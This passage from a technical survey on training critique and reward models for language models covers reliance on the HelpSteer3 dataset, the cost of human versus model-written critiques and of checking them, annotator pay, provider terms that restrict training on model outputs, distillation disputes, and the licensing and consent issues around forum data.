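This argument is weaker than it looks because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference critiques and decided whether other critiques matched them. Strong models may agree with Gemini because they reason alike. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compared models with separate points made by humans, and even the best model recovered only about 40% of them. That test is harder because models must find all the points, not just the decisive ones, but its result is consistent with much more disagreement between models and people.

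### Nearly everything rests on HelpSteer3

All four methods got their human training critiques from HelpSteer3, whose agreement filter favors obvious errors. If the critics tended to overlook a certain kind of error, a rubric writer trained on their critiques would probably omit it from its rubrics for other pairs too.

The gains in accuracy extend to other datasets. Compared with the outcome reward, EnGRICH improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.9 points on HelpSteer3, but by 6.4 on a test of instruction following and 5.1 on a test of writing quality, both judged by different people.

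Human critiques seem to help less on unfamiliar material. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested its trained model on creative writing that a different group of annotators had criticized. The share of human points the model recovered rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, compared with a rise from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3. Training with outcome rewards lowered the share on the creative writing to 16.8%, so the human critiques mainly kept the model's reasons from getting worse there.

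## What does each source cost, and who may use it?

Recent methods rely heavily on HelpSteer3, partly because few other datasets contain human critiques. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba note that these critiques are expensive to collect and that good ones are hard to get. A critique from a strong model often costs about a cent, but the companies that sell access to these models limit which models customers may train on the output. Forum users write critiques for free, but the sites' owners now want to be paid for them.

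### The price of writing a critique

RWS Moravia, the vendor that supplied Shepherd's reviewers, quoted Wang and colleagues at Meta $8 per example. At that price, the 1,317 examples in the final dataset would have cost $10,536. The team probably paid more, because it discarded some examples after reviewers had worked on them.

Cui and colleagues don't say what they paid for UltraFeedback, but the cost can be estimated from their average text lengths. Each request for a critique contained an instruction of about 185 tokens, an answer of about 305, and a fixed prompt of roughly 240. GPT-4 then wrote a critique of about 143 tokens. All 255,864 critiques together took about 187 million input tokens and 36.6 million output tokens.

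The original GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, and Galileo's *Model Insights* gives the same prices for November 2023. At those prices, the critiques would have cost about $7,800, or three cents each, and more than 70% of that would have been for input.

The table below compares this with list prices from late 2026, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The GPT-6 Luna price is from an OpenAI list of September 2026.

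| Teacher | Input / output price per million tokens | All UltraFeedback critiques | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in 2023 | $30 / $60 | $7,800 | 3.0 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,960 | 1.2 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,480 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $740 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $37 | 0.01 cents |

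These figures are rough because each company's models split text into tokens differently. Developers who can wait for results often pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for large batches, and OpenAI takes 30% or 40% off some models if a request can wait two or eight hours. Prices also change quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much until a promotion ended on November 30, 2026.

The table gives the cost for a model that writes its critique immediately, as GPT-4 did. Reasoning models generate reasoning first, which Google Cloud bills as output. If Gemini 4 Carbon used 2,000 tokens of reasoning per critique, the total would rise from $1,480 to about $11,700, more than GPT-4 cost in 2023, even though tokens are much cheaper now.

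UltraFeedback's scores probably cost more than its critiques. For each instruction, GPT-4 processed all four answers together four times, once for each quality it scored. That adds up to about 360 million input tokens, or $10,800 at GPT-4's price, excluding the scoring instructions and GPT-4's replies.

Even so, human writers cost far more than models. At Shepherd's price of $8 per example, a dataset as large as UltraFeedback would cost about $2 million. GPT-6.2 Astra could write about 690 critiques of UltraFeedback's length for the same $8.

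### Checking costs more than writing

A developer who wants only correct critiques also has to pay for checking them, including the ones that fail:

cost per usable critique = (writing cost + checking cost) / share that passes

Suppose a model writes a critique for 2 cents, a person paid $40 an hour spends six minutes checking it, which costs $4, and 70% of critiques pass. Each usable critique then costs $4.02 / 0.7, or $5.74, and would still cost $5.71 if the model's writing were free.

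The same formula gives a rough comparison of the three sources. The $8 is Shepherd's real price, and the other figures are assumptions:

| Source | Writing | Checking | Share that passes | Cost per usable critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reviewer | $8.00 | $4 | 90% | $13.33 |
| Forum | $0.00 | $4 | 50% | $8.00 |
| Strong model | $0.02 | $4 | 70% | $5.74 |

The paid critique costs 400 times as much as the model's before checking, but only 2.3 times as much once the cost of checking is added to both. The gap may be even smaller, because the $8 may already include the quality review that Shepherd's examples went through. The forum figure is the least certain. Checking a reply from r/AskVet or r/AskEngineers could require a vet or an engineer, who would charge more than $40 an hour.

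It can be cheaper to correct a failed critique than to throw it away. If C is the cost of writing and checking one critique, p is the share that passes, and R is the cost of a repair, the two options cost:

- **Discarding failures:** C / p for each usable critique
- **Repairing failures:** C + (1 − p) × R for each usable critique

Repairing is cheaper whenever R is less than C / p, the price of a new usable critique, which is $5.74 in the example. If a repair costs $4, the average cost of a usable critique falls to $5.22, assuming nobody has to recheck the repaired version.

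Having people check every critique in a large dataset is rarely affordable. At $4 each, checking all of UltraFeedback's critiques would cost just over $1 million, about 350 times the cost of generating them with GPT-6.2 Astra. For *ActReview*, people checked 500 of about 40,000 rewritten criticisms. At the same rate, that would cost $2,000, compared with $160,000 for all of them. Checking a sample gives a rough estimate of how many critiques are bad, but the bad ones outside the sample stay in the training data.

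Automatic checks avoid most of this expense. Auto-J's verdict filter cost almost nothing to run because it reused human preferences that someone had already paid to collect.

A model can check the text itself, but reinforcement learning requires a new check for every critique written during training. Wang and colleagues list prices of $15 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $2 for GPT-5 mini. They chose GPT-5 mini, the less accurate of the two. Their dataset has 36,255 pairs with human critiques. If the model in training writes eight critiques per pair and the checker writes 500 tokens about each, the checker writes 145 million tokens in one pass through the data. That costs about $290 with GPT-5 mini and $2,200 with Gemini, not counting input tokens.

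### What annotators earn

Shepherd reports one of the few published prices for a human critique, $8 in 2023. This is what the vendor charged, so the reviewer presumably received less.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe how their two vendors set pay for HelpSteer3 but give no amounts. Scale AI considers the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living when setting pay. Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. The annotators are in more than 80 countries, so pay for the same work could differ greatly.

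At $8 each, the nearly 245,000 critiques in HelpSteer3 would have cost about $1.96 million. The real figure could be well above that, because the critiques are longer than Shepherd's and many required specialists, or well below it, because wages are lower in some of the annotators' countries. NVIDIA also paid for the critiques that the agreement filter removed, up to two of every five.

Another way to estimate the price is to multiply the time a task takes by an hourly wage. OpenAI's contractors took about 50 minutes to review a piece of code without help, which comes to $33 at $40 an hour. The experts who rated critiques of conceptual arguments needed 5 to 15 minutes per rating, or $3.33 to $10 at the same wage. The $4 check in the example is therefore near the low end for difficult material.

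### May a developer train on a model's output?

Paying for a model's critique doesn't always give the buyer the right to train on it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives business customers ownership of the output but bars them from using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, contain a similar ban and also forbid automated extraction of output.

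It isn't obvious whether a critique model competes with OpenAI, because even one that can't hold a conversation can produce verdicts that are used to train a chatbot. An older version of OpenAI's rules, its *Business terms* (2023), was more specific. It let customers train models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell those models. A private model that only labels answers right or wrong might have qualified, but a published model that writes critiques would have been much less likely to.

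The wording also seems to cover more than distillation. GPT-5 mini's judgments determine the rewards for RM-NLHF's critique model, even though the critique model doesn't copy GPT-5 mini's text. On a plain reading, that is still using output to develop a model. A developer who keeps proprietary text out of the training set therefore still has to ask whether using a proprietary model to judge outputs is allowed.

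A customer who breaches the restrictions can face claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the agreement normally bars for both sides. Total liability is still capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as willful misconduct. Disputes go to binding arbitration, so they may never produce a public ruling on what counts as a competing model.

These terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so someone who only downloads a dataset of GPT-4 critiques hasn't necessarily agreed to them. But many developers are OpenAI customers for other reasons, and the agreement doesn't clearly limit its ban to output they requested themselves.

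As of 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from training competing models without its approval, and Google barred developers from using the Gemini API to build competing models.

### Accusations of distillation

The best-known disputes have involved Chinese developers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's responses through fraudulent accounts.

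Some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model. Prometheus's developers used GPT-4 in much the same way, but openly and on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's account is only an accusation, but it shows that a company may object to others collecting its model's judgments as well as its ordinary answers.

### Open-weight teachers

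A developer can avoid most of these restrictions by choosing a teacher whose weights are public. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allowed distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B use the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't forbid training competing models. The developer pays for computing time instead of tokens and gets the probabilities that on-policy distillation requires.

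Models described as "open" can still have conditions on their use. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on Llama's output, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama".

Qwen3-14B's results against GPT-4o in *RM-Distiller* suggest that using an open teacher may reduce quality only slightly. If a company plans to sell its critique model, a slightly weaker open teacher may be a better choice than a stronger one with unclear permission. Unclear permission matters less for a university team that only wants to publish an experiment, although the terms don't exempt research as such.

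### Forum text: free to read, harder to license

Stack Exchange publishes its users' posts under Creative Commons licenses (CC BY-SA). Anyone may copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the author and release adaptations under the same terms. A dataset can meet these conditions by storing the author's name and a link with each critique. It is less clear how these conditions apply to a trained model, which can't credit the thousands of people whose replies shaped it. Courts have not settled whether such a model counts as an adaptation.

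In 2024, Stack Exchange began asking people who download its public data to agree not to use the file to train large language models. That restriction fits poorly with the data's license, which allows any use on the same conditions, but a developer who clicks "agree" has still made a promise to the company, separate from the license.

Reddit is more restrictive. Users keep the rights to their posts, and the terms of Reddit's data service don't allow developers to train models on those posts without the rights holders' permission. In 2023, Reddit also cut off general access to Pushshift, the archive that Shepherd's developers used, so another team couldn't simply repeat their method on newer posts.

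Reddit and Stack Overflow now sell access to their text. In early 2024, Reddit signed a deal with Google that Reuters reported to be worth about $60 million a year, and it signed one with OpenAI a few months later. Stack Overflow also made agreements with Google and OpenAI that year. These deals suit companies that want an entire site's text. A small team looking for a few thousand good critiques would probably struggle to get its own license.

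Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping the site without permission, which Anthropic disputed. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and several firms that it accused of collecting Reddit posts through Google's search results. Shepherd took about 6,700 critiques from forums, too few to attract a dispute of this size, but companies can no longer assume that publicly readable text is free to use.

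### How HelpSteer3 avoided these problems

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released HelpSteer3 under CC-BY-4.0. Anyone may use and adapt the dataset, including in commercial products, as long as they credit the source. Unlike Stack Exchange's license, CC-BY-4.0 doesn't require adaptations to carry the same terms.

To release the dataset under that license, NVIDIA also needed the right to publish the answers, because a critique is of little use without the answer it criticizes. NVIDIA took the users' requests from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of conversations with ChatGPT, but left out ChatGPT's replies. When a request came late in a conversation, other models wrote new replies to the earlier requests. Most of these models had licenses that allow commercial use. For two models from the French company Mistral, NVIDIA signed a contract that let it publish their answers under CC-BY-4.0.

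The ban on using language models to write critiques also protects the license. If an annotator secretly pasted in a critique from ChatGPT, the dataset would contain restricted text labeled as human-written. OpenAI also forbids individual users from presenting output as human-written. With 7,000 annotators, the dataset may include a few such critiques despite the vendors' precautions.

Data built from an open dataset can still be restricted. For example, R-Align's reference critiques come partly from Gemini-3-Pro, so Google's terms matter for anyone who trains on them.

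### Consent and personal data

HelpSteer3's annotators agreed to let their work be used to train models, and they skipped requests that contained names, addresses, phone numbers or other personal details. Wang and colleagues describe the ShareGPT conversations as voluntarily shared, but a user who shared a chat with friends may not have expected it to be used for training.

Forum users didn't consent to their posts being used as training data. Someone who describes symptoms on r/AskDocs wants medical advice, and the person who corrects the first answer wants to help. Wang and colleagues at Meta don't describe filtering personal information out of the forum data they used for Shepherd. Archives can also keep posts that users later deleted.

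Distillation raises a privacy problem when the answers come from a company's users, because each request sends a conversation to the teacher's developer. OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data unless they agree. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. A developer that runs an open-weight teacher on its own computers doesn't have to send the conversations to anyone, but still needs the right to use them for training.
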